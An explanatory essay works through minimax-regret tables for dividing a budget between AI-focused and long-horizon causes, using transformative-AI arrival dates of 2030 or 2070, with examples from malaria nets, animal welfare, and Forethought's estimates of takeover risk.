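# Regret tables for dividing resources between AI-focused and long-horizon causes when transformative AI may arrive around 2030 or 2070

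## The allocation problem and how a regret table works

A funder must commit one budget now and has two causes to choose between. The AI-focused option, A, is spending that aims to make the arrival of transformative AI go well, such as research into keeping advanced systems under human control. The long-horizon option, L, is spending on a different cause whose benefits come mostly over later decades. Which option does more good depends heavily on when transformative AI arrives, and nobody knows when that will be. A regret table lists what each option would achieve under each possible arrival date and how far it would fall short of the best option for that date. The minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

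Definitions of transformative AI are based on its effects on the world. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy adopted the term in 2016 for AI that causes a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser (2019) restated this definition in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”* because most people who encountered it had misread it. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, sets the threshold in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) at civilisational change, such as AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. Ord chose this threshold because most plans need to produce results before it, and those that mature afterwards will probably face heavy disruption. That difference matters to a funder choosing between A and L.

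The arrival date is the year in which AI crosses this threshold. Ord concedes that this year may be hard to identify afterwards, but an error of a few years matters little when comparing 2030 with 2070.

### The base table

An option's payoff is the good it achieves if transformative AI arrives on a given date. Suppose that A has a payoff of 15 if transformative AI arrives in 2030 and 2 if it arrives in 2070, while L has payoffs of 6 and 10. These numbers are invented, in arbitrary units, and are not based on any forecast or cost-effectiveness study. They reflect the assumption that money for AI work does the most good when transformative AI is close, and that a slow-maturing cause does the most good when it has decades to take effect.

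Regret is the payoff of the best option for a given date, minus the payoff of the option chosen. Writing u(x, s) for the payoff of option x at date s:

R(x, s) = (max over z of u(z, s)) − u(x, s)

Here z ranges over every option in the table. Under minimax regret, we choose the option x with the smallest maximum regret R(x, s) across all dates s.

Regret is calculated within each column. For 2030, the best payoff is A's 15, so A has a regret of 0 and L has a regret of 15 − 6 = 9. For 2070, the best payoff is L's 10, so L has a regret of 0 and A has a regret of 10 − 2 = 8.

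| Option | Payoff, 2030 | Payoff, 2070 | Regret, 2030 | Regret, 2070 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (AI-focused) | 15 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| L (long-horizon) | 6 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

A's largest regret is 8 and L's is 9, so the rule picks A by a margin of one unit. If L's payoff in 2030 had been 7.5 instead of 6, its largest regret would have been 7.5 and the rule would have picked L.

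For each arrival date, at least one option must have zero regret and none can have negative regret, so a table that breaks either rule contains an error. If two options tie on largest regret, the usual practice is to drop any option that never does better than another and does worse for at least one date.

### Savage, Wald and the worst case

The rule goes back to a 1951 article by the statistician Leonard Savage, written after the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* asked him for an informal account of Abraham Wald's book *Statistical Decision Functions* (Giocoli 2011, *From Wald to Savage*). Wald had treated a statistical problem as a game against Nature, in which the statistician picks a procedure and Nature picks the true state of the world. Since the statistician cannot know Nature's pick, Wald thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if Nature wanted to do the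 most harm.

Wald measured harm as negative income, so minimizing the worst possible harm means choosing the option whose smallest payoff is largest, a rule now called maximin. In his article, Savage instead measured harm as the gap between the most one could have earned in a state and what one did earn.

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972, first published 1954) claims little credit for the change. Wald had regarded problems in which the best act in each state has an income of exactly zero as typical, and in those problems the two measures are the same. Savage disliked the name "regret" and preferred "loss", because regret sounds like a feeling and suggests that the chooser will find out what the other option would have done. A funder who backs L may never learn what A would have achieved. The 8 and the 9 in the table are differences between payoffs, whether or not the funder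 feels any regret.

The two rules disagree on the base table. A's smallest payoff is 2 and L's is 6, so maximin picks L. A cautious funder might reasonably want the guaranteed 6, but maximin can go wrong when every option does badly on one of the dates. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) describes the general case, in which one "disaster" scenario has higher costs than any other whatever the planner does. A rule based only on the worst cost then picks the option that is least bad in that scenario, even if the options hardly differ there. Suppose the funder adds an arrival date of 2028, too soon for either grant to have done much.

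| Option | Payoff, 2028 | Payoff, 2030 | Payoff, 2070 | Smallest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | 15 | 2 | 1.1 | 8 |
| L | 1.0 | 6 | 10 | 1.0 | 9 |

Maximin now picks A because A's entry for 2028 is a tenth of a unit higher than L's. If the two entries were swapped, it would pick L. The eight or nine units at stake on the other dates do not affect the result. The regrets for 2028 are 0 and 0.1, far too small to be any option's largest regret, so the regret rule gives the same answer with or without the new date.

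A related weakness of maximin is that its choice can depend on costs that no option affects. Suppose early arrival brings losses to the world worth 20 units, whichever cause the funder supports, and the funder decides to count them. The payoffs for 2030 become −5 for A and −14 for L, and maximin switches from L to A. The regrets remain 0 and 9, because the 20 cancels in the subtraction. Anderson and Zachary give the example of British planners deciding how much electricity generation to build. Under a worst-cost rule, the expense of a hydrogen network would influence that decision, although it has nothing to do with generating capacity. Using regrets also saves the funder work, because the funder has to estimate only the difference the grant makes and not the total value of a world in which AI arrives in 2030, which is very hard to estimate.

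Savage also objected that maximin can make evidence worthless. For example, someone owns a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it means a loss of 1 unit whether or not it is defective, while using it means a loss of 10 if it is defective and a gain of 1 if it is sound. A maximin chooser replaces the ladder however many tests suggest it is sound, because any plan that sometimes involves using it has an average loss above 1 if the ladder is defective.

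Discarding the ladder has a regret of 0 if it is defective and 2 if it is sound, while using it has a regret of 9 if it is defective and 0 if it is sound. If a test errs one time in ten in either direction, using the ladder only when it passes has an average regret of 0.9 if it is defective and 0.2 if it is sound. Both are well under 2, the maximum regret of always discarding the ladder, so someone minimizing maximum regret would follow the test. The funder with the 2028 column faces the same kind of choice as the ladder's owner. Under maximin, only certainty of a late date could move the money from A to L.

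Anderson and Zachary compared the rules on random tables rather than on examples built to make maximin look bad. Each table had two equally likely scenarios and three options, with every cost drawn independently between 0 and 1. Choosing by worst cost gave an average cost of 0.3429, and choosing by worst regret gave 0.3286. Picking the option with the lowest average cost gives 0.325, the best possible result under those assumptions. On these tables, minimax regret closes most of the gap between maximin and the best possible result, though that gap is small.

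That last benchmark is the expected-value rule, which weights each payoff by the probability of its date and picks the highest total. With even odds on 2030 and 2070, A has an expected payoff of 8.5 and L has 8. With a one-in-four chance of 2030, A has 5.25 and L has 9. Minimax regret picks A both times because it doesn't use probabilities. The two rules differ because minimax regret uses the largest regret instead of the average one. Subtracting payoffs to get regrets doesn't cause the difference, since, as Anderson and Zachary point out, minimising *expected* regret gives the same choice as minimising expected cost.

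### Why a funder might want a rule without probabilities

The obvious reason is that experts disagree widely about when transformative AI will arrive. Ord's own 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100. Any single figure for the chance of arrival by 2030 is open to dispute, and the funder cannot prove it right.

Savage believed firmly in personal probability, but he still saw some sense in the minimax rule for a person whose own judgements are vague. Such a person may lean towards one act on a rough estimate of the odds but not trust the estimate enough to act on it. They can still be confident that the minimax act cannot lose more than a certain amount.

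A board of trustees adds a second difficulty, because its members may hold definite views that conflict. Savage's 1951 article recommended the rule for this case, as a compromise that keeps small "the greatest violence done to anyone's opinion", in the words that Giocoli quotes. Like jurors, the members share the same values but assign different probabilities. Suppose one trustee is sure of 2030 and another is sure of 2070. Funding A then has a regret of 8 units in the second trustee's view, and funding L has a regret of 9 in the first's. The base table therefore works for the board with the same numbers, with trustees in place of dates. Savage also called this procedure "flagrantly undemocratic", and it is, because the answer is still A when nine trustees expect 2070 and one expects 2030.

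Public bodies have a more practical motive. Their choices can decide whether a firm succeeds or fails, so they want a clear procedure that leaves no room for suspicion of favouritism. Anderson and Zachary report that planners value minimax regret partly for that reason. The method is often called "least worst regret", and researchers have proposed it for flood defences, waste management and the siting of facilities. A foundation that publishes its reasoning is in a similar position. Outsiders can check a table of payoffs line by line, but a programme officer's probability estimate is much harder to audit. However, Anderson and Zachary warn that the method often replaces arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. A funder who picks the dates can steer the result about as easily as one who picks the probabilities.

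Savage came to accept deeper objections to the rule. The 1972 preface to *The Foundations of Statistics* counts minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics. The book already contained a damaging example, in which someone in the early 1950s is offered an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars will be obsolete by 1970. Almost anyone would have thought this a bad bet, but the rule, which in Savage's version allows choice by lot, recommends tossing a coin to decide whether to accept. More generally, theorems that began with Savage's work show that a person whose choices meet certain reasonable axioms must act as if maximising expected utility. A rule that implies no probabilities will therefore break at least one of those axioms in some choices.

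Savage kept the rule only as a rule of thumb, which seems acceptable when the largest regret it allows is small compared with the regret the serious alternatives might bring. The base table does not meet that condition well. A funder who follows the rule accepts a possible regret of 8 to avoid a possible regret of 9, and someone with even a weak opinion about the date could reasonably ignore so small a difference. Dividing the budget between A and L can reduce the largest regret considerably, which strengthens the case for the rule.

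Ord raises a different objection in an interview with Robert Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), which lists fourteen common mistakes, including choosing a plan to minimise regret instead of maximising impact. He is mainly concerned with the feeling of regret. People shy away from a project when they imagine spending years on it only for AI to suddenly make it obsolete, but he argues that feeling like a "chump" is different from having made the wrong decision in expectation.

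Applying the arithmetical rule need not lead to that mistake. Ord's example is a five-year project that might lose up to half its expected value because AI arrives first, but would otherwise have ten or a hundred times the impact. Suppose the quick alternative is worth 1 on either date, and the project is worth 0 if AI comes early and 10 if it comes late. The project's largest regret is 1 and the alternative's is 9, so minimax regret favors the project, as Ord would. The objection does apply to a funder who has a fairly settled view of the odds but ignores it. If the chance of AI arriving around 2030 is one in four, following the rule means giving up 3.75 units of expected good.

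### The order of work

A funder starts by filling the cells with estimates of what each cause would achieve under each arrival date. The next step is to choose a unit of loss, because measuring the same shortfall as good forgone or as money wasted can favor different options. The funder then sets the dates and carefully lists the options. Adding an option that nobody ends up funding can still change which one comes out best. With these in place, the funder can consider how to divide the budget and what forecasts of the arrival date can add. Finally, the funder checks the table by changing the doubtful numbers and seeing whether the choice changes.

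## Estimating what each cause achieves if AI arrives early or late

The base table simply assumes its four payoffs. To estimate them, a funder splits each project's benefits at the arrival date. Benefits that have already reached people by then are safe from whatever AI does next, but later ones may not be. The payoff is therefore everything achieved before arrival, plus a share of what would have followed:

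payoff = (benefits before arrival) + r × (benefits after arrival)

The survival fraction, r, is the share of the later benefits that still counts once AI has arrived. It is 0 if AI makes the rest of the project pointless, 1 if AI leaves those benefits unchanged, and above 1 if AI makes the project's results more valuable.

Suppose L achieves nothing until 2032 and then produces one unit of good a year for ten years. If AI arrives in 2070, L produces all ten units before then and its payoff is 10. If AI arrives in 2030, L produces all ten afterwards and its payoff is 10r. The base table's figure of 6 therefore corresponds to an r of 0.6.

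A's payoff for 2030 is 15, so L's regret for that date is 15 − 10r. A's largest regret stays at 8, so the rule switches to L once r exceeds 0.7.

| Survival fraction r | L's payoff, 2030 | L's largest regret | A's largest regret | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 | 8 | A |
| 0.3 | 3 | 12 | 8 | A |
| 0.6 | 6 | 9 | 8 | A |
| 0.7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | Tie |
| 0.8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | L |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 8 | L |

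The choice also depends on when the project starts. If L's ten years began in 2027, three units would arrive before 2030 and seven after. With r still at 0.6, the payoff would be 3 + 4.2 = 7.2 and the regret 7.8, just low enough for the rule to pick L.

Published cost-effectiveness estimates may already include an allowance for AI. In 2022, the charity evaluator GiveWell discounted future benefits by 4% a year, including 1.4 percentage points for major changes to the world. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, a forum post from that year, started from a forecast that gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040, 18 years away. If the yearly chance x is constant, then (1 − x)^18 = 0.5, so x is about 3.8%. Raising the total discount rate from 4% to 7% would have reduced the estimated value of deworming charities by about 45%.

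That method spreads the risk of AI over every future year, but each column of a regret table assumes a single arrival date. A funder who copies a discounted estimate into the 2030 column and then multiplies it by r counts the same risk twice. To avoid this, the funder has to remove the allowance for AI from the estimate first.

### Does early AI make other work useless?

Some people who favour AI work believe that r is close to zero for almost everything else. They have three different reasons.

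The optimistic reason to give other causes' later results less weight if AI arrives early is that well-behaved superhuman AI will solve the problems they work on. A malaria charity's results after 2030 would count for little if AI was about to eradicate malaria anyway. This argument is most convincing where the main thing missing is an invention, and in malaria's case no industry lobbies against eradication. But somebody also has to make an invention practical, pay for it and get it past laws and customs. Effective HIV drugs have existed for decades, and people still die when governments cut the programmes that deliver them.

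Factory farming is harder still, because meat companies will also have AI and could use it to run cheaper and larger farms. An AI that faithfully serves most people's present wishes might even help these companies, since most people buy their meat. Cheap cultivated meat, grown from animal cells without raising an animal, would still need factories and willing customers.

*The future will be weirder than that* rejects this picture. It argues that either AI progress slows down or superintelligent AI changes the world beyond recognition, with no plausible middle ground in which transformative AI arrives but factory farming persists. Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Under Ord's threshold, AI that doubles the pace of science counts as transformative, and factory farms could easily persist for many years after it arrives, though they are much less likely to survive AI that can redesign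 the whole economy. A funder should decide which kind of AI the 2030 column refers to before choosing r.

The pessimistic reason is that AI will escape human control and kill or permanently disempower everyone, so that nothing else will have mattered. If the chance of such a catastrophe after early arrival is 10%, later benefits keep their value in the other 90% of cases, and r is 0.9. On its own, this argument brings r below 0.7 only if the chance is above 30%. A nuclear war would also wipe out most of what charities achieve, but few people conclude that every charity should work on preventing one. Some AI catastrophes would leave people and animals alive, but under a lasting dictatorship or with far more factory farming, and earlier work against those outcomes would then be worth more.

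The third reason is that AI might disrupt politics and the economy so much that today's plans stop working, even if it neither solves the world's problems nor ends the world. A restaurant chain's pledge to buy cage-free eggs is worth little if the chain goes out of business. On this view, the funder should save the money until things settle.

But a field that stops work to wait loses its staff and their expertise. Some results, such as evidence about which animals can suffer, should remain useful after almost any upheaval. Confident predictions of upheaval have also been wrong before. In 1951 Bertrand Russell predicted that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end in human extinction, barbarism or a single world government. Instead, ordinary diplomacy and conventional armies continued to matter. Disruption threatens AI work too, because research on today's models may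 not apply to those of 2030, so a funder who marks down L for this reason should also consider marking down A.

These arguments suggest estimating r by multiplying the chances that civilisation survives, that the problem still exists, and that the project's results still work, each assuming that the earlier conditions hold. L's later benefits count only if all three conditions are met. If the chances are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.85, r is about 0.61, close to the base table's figure. If all three are 0.9, r is 0.73 and the rule switches to L. Nobody can estimate such chances to the nearest tenth, so the estimates are far too imprecise to settle the example's choice between A and L.

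The right value of r is less clear when a funder has no idea how AI will affect a project. Harris (2025), in *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon*, recommends that advocates who think they cannot predict or influence AI's course focus on immediate results. They would count only effects before AI arrives, which sets r at 0. But one could argue that AI is as likely to help the project as to hinder it, so the funder should keep the original estimate.

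I think each answer suits a different kind of uncertainty. If a result will certainly do good, and AI might raise its value by half or cut it by half, the possibilities offset each other and r stays near 1. If nobody can tell whether the result will do good or harm, its expected value is near 0 and so is r. Saving a child from malaria is good in almost any future. Training an AI on today's ideas about farm animals is more doubtful, because it might preserve a kind of farming that would otherwise have died out.

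So r is probably above 0 for many projects, but the rule selects L only if r is above 0.7. If AI removes between half and nine-tenths of L's later value, r lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and the rule selects A throughout that range even though L is far from useless.

Another objection, which does not depend on r, is that AI work may do more good than other causes, however well they survive. Conrad (2026), in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, urges funders of global health and animal welfare to prepare for early arrival. A commenter found it "very weird" to accept that AI is close without reconsidering whether to work on AI itself. Conrad, who makes grants for alternatives to meat, agreed that others should consider it but thought that few would move. Grantmakers know their existing field best, and their identities and organisations tie them to it.

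This objection concerns A's 15 in the table, not L's 6. Even if r is 1, meaning L loses nothing to AI, L's payoff for 2030 is only 10, which is 5 less than A's. Minimax regret would still pick L, because A falls short by 8 if AI arrives in 2070. For minimax regret to pick A instead, A's 2030 payoff would have to be above 18. People who make this objection generally believe that the true figure is far higher. Whether the 2030 column should reflect the full stakes of the transition depends on how the funder measures losses.

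### How quickly other causes pay back

L is a slow project, but many projects outside AI, such as distributing malaria nets, are much faster. Most countries with a heavy malaria burden distribute new nets every 36 months, but GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) estimates that nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) stay in good condition for only about 18 months. In May 2026 GiveWell approved $276 million for nets that will reach Congolese households between 2027 and 2029. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* reports that more than 80% of infants sleep under a net just after a campaign, falling to around 50% after two years and 20% after three.

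These figures give a rough value for the cell if we assume that use falls in a straight line between those points, that protection is proportional to use, and that a third of the nets go out each January from 2027 to 2029. By January 2030, the 2027 nets will have given all their protection, the 2028 nets about 79% of it and the 2029 nets about 44%, so about three-quarters of the total protection comes before a 2030 arrival. Even if r is 0, the grant would keep most of its value, while L would lose everything.

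That calculation counts the benefit at the time the net protects the child. If the funder instead counts the years a saved child goes on to live, nearly all the benefit comes after 2030 and r matters a lot. A commenter on *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* argued that life-saving work needs discounting only for the chance of extinction or global catastrophe. A saved life might be worth more than usual if AI brings better health or longer lives, which would put r above 1. The same commenter noted that extra income, by contrast, matters less to people whom AI has already made richer.

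At least one large funder has started to consider AI timelines when deciding how soon to spend. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains why the grantmaker, formerly called Open Philanthropy, raised its commitment from $175 million. The main reason was that it expected much more money for global health in later years. AI was a secondary reason, because Coefficient Giving expects that transformative AI, if the world handles it safely, could make everyone much richer and reduce the need for such giving. Shorter timelines are therefore a reason to spend a fixed health budget sooner, which in the table moves benefits to before AI arrives.

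Farmed-animal projects vary more in how soon they help. *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?* (Hazo, 2025) compares these delays. A machine that stuns animals before slaughter can help as soon as a plant installs it. Converting a building to cage-free egg production takes months or years. Lower demand for beef may not help any cattle for 18 to 22 months, the usual age at slaughter, because farmers are already raising the animals. New laws tend to be slow. Cultivated meat is not yet produced industrially, so it could not replace much ordinary meat by 2030.

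Corporate campaigns, in which advocates press companies to adopt welfare standards, fall somewhere in between. Harris says that many take three to five years to make a difference. A campaigner replied to Hazo that some changes are quicker than they look. Supplies of slower-growing chickens can now expand in a year or two, because breeders have already built up the parent flocks. The campaigner also pointed out that changing the breed improves a chicken's welfare much more than changing the method of slaughter. A slower project can still do more good than a fast one if it achieves enough before 2030.

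A comparison from the same discussion shows how the arrival date can reverse the ranking of two projects. One saves four animals a year indefinitely, and the other saves five a year for ten years. If only animals saved before AI arrives count, and it arrives in 20 years, the first project saves 80 and the second saves 50. If AI arrives in ten years, the first saves only 40, while the second still saves 50.

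Harris calls moving everything towards quick results reasonable, but is least optimistic about this response because it lowers the chance that factory farming will have mostly ended by the time AI arrives. If AI then locks in existing practices, the slow work would have mattered most.

Building institutions is usually the slowest work, but it also has the strongest case for an r above 1. Mousa, a program officer at Coefficient Giving, argued in a 2026 call for proposals that AI could compress decades of medical discovery into a few years. The obstacle would then be testing and approving new treatments and getting them to poor countries. Clinical trial networks and competent regulators take a long time to build, and they would be worth far more in that world than in one where new drugs arrive at the usual pace. Conrad similarly argues that if AI speeds up research on cultivated meat, policy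 and regulation become the bottleneck, and work on them looks more valuable.

If L were a project of this kind with r at 1.6, its payoff for 2030 would be 16, so it would beat A on both dates and have no regret. I would want strong evidence before entering such a figure, because L's benefits start in 2032. A regulator that L pays for would still be unfinished when AI arrives in 2030, and a government in upheaval might never finish it.

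### What AI work achieves at each date

Estimating A's payoffs requires a different method because most of the benefit comes from how the transition itself goes. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares how much good such work can do under different timelines. It defines "leverage" as the expected impact of a strategy if a given timeline is correct, which is what each cell of the table records.

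Forethought describes three scenarios, which differ in when AI can do all AI research and development without humans.

- **By the end of 2027.** An American company that leads today probably gets there first, and the world looks much as it does now. People working on AI safety have plenty of money but too little time to spend most of it well.
- **By the end of 2035.** The United States probably still leads, but China might. Governments and businesses have had years to get used to AI, and progress after this point is probably slower than in the 2027 scenario.
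- **By the end of 2045.** The two countries are about equally likely to lead. Safety researchers have had two more decades to learn and grow, and they may be able to use large amounts of human-level AI labour during the transition.

These dates do not exactly match the columns of the base table. The 2030 column falls between the first two scenarios, and none of the scenarios is close to 2070. Full automation of AI research may also come somewhat before AI transforms the world.

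Forethought divides impact into two parts. Let P be the chance of avoiding an AI takeover, and V the value of the future if humanity avoids one. Takeover impact is the increase in P multiplied by V. Trajectory impact is the increase in V multiplied by P, and preventing a coup that uses AI is one way to raise V. Preventing a takeover is therefore worth more if AI arrives when a future without a takeover would go well, and improving the future is worth more if AI arrives when a takeover is unlikely.

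The note's appendix estimates V for each scenario. It assumes that nearly all the value lies in reaching a future close to the best possible one, and that any of four kinds of failure would prevent this. Two estimators, Mia and Will, gave a probability of avoiding each failure, assuming that the world had avoided a takeover and the failures listed before it. V is the product of these four probabilities.

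| Condition (Mia / Will) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group controls nearly all resources | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| People with good enough values hold power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People reflect well and can combine their values | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
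| Product (V) | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

Forethought concludes that the future is worth 30–50% more on medium timelines than on short ones, and 55–90% more on medium timelines than on long ones. The 90% figure comes from an arithmetic error in the appendix, which gives Mia's product for 2045 as 0.14 when the four numbers multiply to 0.157. Correcting the error makes the advantage of medium over long timelines roughly 60–75%.

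Short timelines do worse mainly because a small group is more likely to seize power, and long ones because authoritarian governments, especially China's, are likely to have more influence. Mia's values are several times higher than Will's, but their ratios between dates are fairly similar, and comparing A's payoffs across columns depends on those ratios. Both sets of values are guesses. Forethought says that short timelines could have ranked highest if the estimates had been made on a different day, and it considers the general method more important than the numbers.

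The best date to aim for also depends on whether one is contributing work or money. Reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario is worth as much as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well achieve the larger reduction on the short timeline, because few others will be working on the problem. Money is harder to use quickly, because it takes time to set up organisations and train researchers. Forethought therefore thinks that people working directly to prevent takeover should lean towards short timelines, and funders towards dates closer to 2035. For trajectory impact, it tentatively favours timelines of more than ten years, because takeover is less likely on them.

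This matters for A, which is a grant of money. In the base table, A's payoff falls 87%, from 15 to 2. Changes in V cannot explain much of that drop, since V falls by only about a quarter between 2027 and 2045 on Mia's estimates and hardly at all on Will's. If the estimates for 2045 are any guide to 2070, most of the drop must come from the grant reducing risk by less. This could happen because takeover risk may be lower on long timelines, governments and other donors will have had time to act, and the leading projects may be in places where today's safety community has little influence. But money given now can also grow into something larger, so a payoff of 2 is a pessimistic assumption that a funder should be able to defend.

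With two options and two dates, the minimax-regret choice is always the option with the larger total payoff across both dates, here A with 17 against 16 for L. An extra unit of payoff in 2070 therefore helps A as much as an extra unit in 2030.

Some kinds of AI work should still be valuable if AI arrives late. Teaching students and training researchers pays off over decades, as does supporting politicians early in their careers. Forethought also mentions building a community of AI safety researchers in China, which would take a long time and matter more if China takes the lead. *How should we adapt animal advocacy to near-term AGI?* argues the same for relationships with AI companies, which give advocates credibility and a way to be heard even if advanced AI is decades away. Detailed plans for using today's safety techniques, however, are most useful if AI arrives soon.

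Crediting a grant with all of a field's later growth can make field-building look better than it is. Forethought puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community, which supports much of this work, at 10–25% a year. At 10%, a field becomes nearly seven times larger in 20 years. Much of that growth would have happened without the grant, so only the part the grant adds belongs in the cell. A movement can also shrink or drift from its aims.

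Suppose the funder moves some of A's money from urgent research to training, which lowers the 2030 payoff from 15 to 13 and raises the 2070 payoff from 2 to 4. The total is still 17, so A still ranks above L under the rule. But A's largest regret falls from 8 to 6, because the grant now does more good if AI arrives late.

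## Counting losses in welfare or in resources

The regrets so far are amounts of good not done, but a funder can also measure the same mistake in money. If transformative AI arrives in 2070, a grant to A achieves 2 units of good. L could have achieved those 2 units for a fraction of the budget, so the loss is the rest of the budget.

Welfare regret is the shortfall in good, as in the base table. Resource regret is the part of the budget that the funder could have saved by reaching the same welfare through the best option for that date. The calculation is simple if returns are proportional, so that half the money does half the good. If a budget B produces u* units through the best option, then u units would have cost B × u/u*, and the saving is:

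resource regret = B × (1 − u/u*)

With a budget of $100 million, A produces 2 units if AI arrives in 2070. L would have produced the same amount for $20 million, so A has a resource regret of $80 million. If AI arrives in 2030, L produces 6 units, which A would have produced for $40 million, so L has a resource regret of $60 million.

| Option | Welfare regret, 2030 | Welfare regret, 2070 | Resource regret, 2030 | Resource regret, 2070 |
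|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 8 | $0 | $80m |
| L | 9 | 0 | $60m | $0 |

Minimising the largest welfare regret means choosing A, whose largest regret is 8, compared with 9 for L. Minimising the largest resource regret means choosing L, whose largest regret is $60 million, compared with $80 million for A. These figures assume that returns are proportional to spending. If A's first dollars did more good than its last, achieving the same benefit as L by funding A would have cost less than $40 million, and L's resource regret would be higher.

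### Why the choice reverses

The two measures rank L and A differently because the cost of a unit of good depends on when AI arrives. Under the best option, a unit costs about $6.7 million if AI arrives in 2030 and $10 million if it arrives in 2070. L falls short by 9 units in the 2030 case, a loss of $60 million, while A falls short by 8 units in the 2070 case, a loss of $80 million.

With two options and two dates, minimising welfare regret means choosing the option with the larger total payoff, as noted earlier. If all the payoffs are positive, minimising resource regret means choosing the option whose payoffs have the larger product. A has the smaller resource regret only if 2/10 is greater than 6/15, or equivalently if 15 × 2 is greater than 6 × 10. Since the products are 30 for A and 60 for L, L has the smaller resource regret.

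Multiplying the payoffs favours options that do fairly well on both dates. If some of A's money goes into training, so that its payoffs are 13 and 4, its product rises from 30 to 52. With payoffs of 12 and 5, its product would be 60, the same as L's. Under resource regret, doubling A's payoff for 2070 from 2 to 4 helps A as much as doubling its payoff for 2030 from 15 to 30, whereas under welfare regret the extra 15 units would help far more than the extra 2.

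### Absolute and relative regret

Both measures are standard in robust optimisation, a branch of operations research for finding decisions that perform well across a range of scenarios. *Robust Discrete Optimization* (Kouvelis and Yu, 1997) distinguishes three kinds of robust decision, and *Relative Robust Portfolio Optimization* (Hauser, Krishnamurthy and Tütüncü, 2013) gives a formula for each.

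| Kouvelis and Yu's name | What the decision does | Equivalent here |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute robust | Makes the smallest payoff as large as possible | Maximin |
| Robust deviation | Makes the largest value of u* − u as small as possible | Minimax welfare regret |
| Relative robust | Makes the largest value of (u* − u)/u* as small as possible | Minimax resource regret |

The last fraction is also called relative regret. Resource regret is relative regret multiplied by the budget, so the two measures lead to the same choice when the budget is fixed.

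"Absolute" has two meanings in this literature. "Absolute regret" is the difference u* − u, but an "absolute robust" decision maximizes the worst-case payoff and does not use regret. *Relative Robust and Adaptive Optimization* compares relative and absolute objectives on problems such as inventory control and siting facilities, and concludes that the relative solutions may suit a decision maker's attitude to risk better. Because "absolute" there refers to the worst-case payoff, this is evidence against maximin, not against welfare regret.

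The two measures also appear in robust decision-making, a method that uses computers to test plans against many plausible futures. RAND's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) defines regret as a difference but offers relative regret as a sometimes useful alternative, because people may mind falling $100 short of the best strategy more when that strategy earns $200 than when it earns $1,000,000. The book defines a robust strategy as one with small regret across many futures and many ways of valuing the results. Neither A nor L meets that standard, since A could waste four-fifths of the budget and L three-fifths.

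### When early arrival has much higher stakes

Many people who favour AI work say that early AI has existential stakes, meaning that humanity's survival or whole long-term future depends on how the transition goes. There are several ways to include this claim in the 2030 column, and they affect regret very differently. In all of them, A's regrets for 2070 stay at 8 units and $80 million.

| Assumption about 2030 | A's payoff | L's payoff | L's welfare regret | L's resource regret |
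|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base table | 15 | 6 | 9 | $60m |
| Both causes do ten times as much good | 150 | 60 | 90 | $60m |
| Only AI work does ten times as much good | 150 | 6 | 144 | $96m |
| The world loses 20 units whatever the funder does | −5 | −14 | 9 | No valid answer |

Both causes might help humanity get through the transition, L by strengthening international institutions and A by paying for technical safety research. If so, and if the future at stake is ten times as valuable as the funder assumed, both payoffs rise tenfold. L's welfare regret is then 90 and A's is 8, so A is easily the better choice by that measure. L's resource regret stays the same, because A would still have matched L's result for $40 million. L therefore remains the better choice by resource regret.

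Suppose the chance of early arrival is only 1%. With both 2030 payoffs multiplied by ten, L's expected payoff is 10.5 and A's is about 3.5, but minimising welfare regret still picks A. Lempert and colleagues list this as one of the known faults of the minimax rule. The rule can give clearly unreasonable results when an unlikely event has very large consequences.

*Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) makes a related criticism, calling regret rules "inherently optimistic" because they count a missed gain in the best case as much as a loss in the worst. A regret-minimising choice can even give less protection in the worst case than planning for the forecast. In the example, the best case for the grant is AI arriving in 2030, even though the world may then be in great danger. L guarantees at least 10 units on either date, but choosing A for the sake of the 150 leaves the funder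 with 2 if AI arrives late.

Most people who talk about existential stakes probably mean that AI work in particular becomes more valuable, and that does change resource regret. Once A's payoff for 2030 exceeds 30, with L's still at 6, choosing L would waste more than $80 million, and both measures favor A.

That response is limited, because as long as L does some good in 2030, its resource regret stays below $100 million, however large A's payoff becomes. If A achieved nothing in 2070, its resource regret would be the full $100 million. The rule would then pick L even if A's payoff for 2030 were a billion units. A funder who thinks AI work has a real chance of preventing extinction should not accept a measure that leads to this choice.

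### Zero points and harm

The 20-unit loss, which cancelled out of the regrets earlier, is an example of a shift, which raises or lowers every payoff in a column by the same amount. Shifting a column changes resource regret but not welfare regret, and rescaling it changes only welfare regret.

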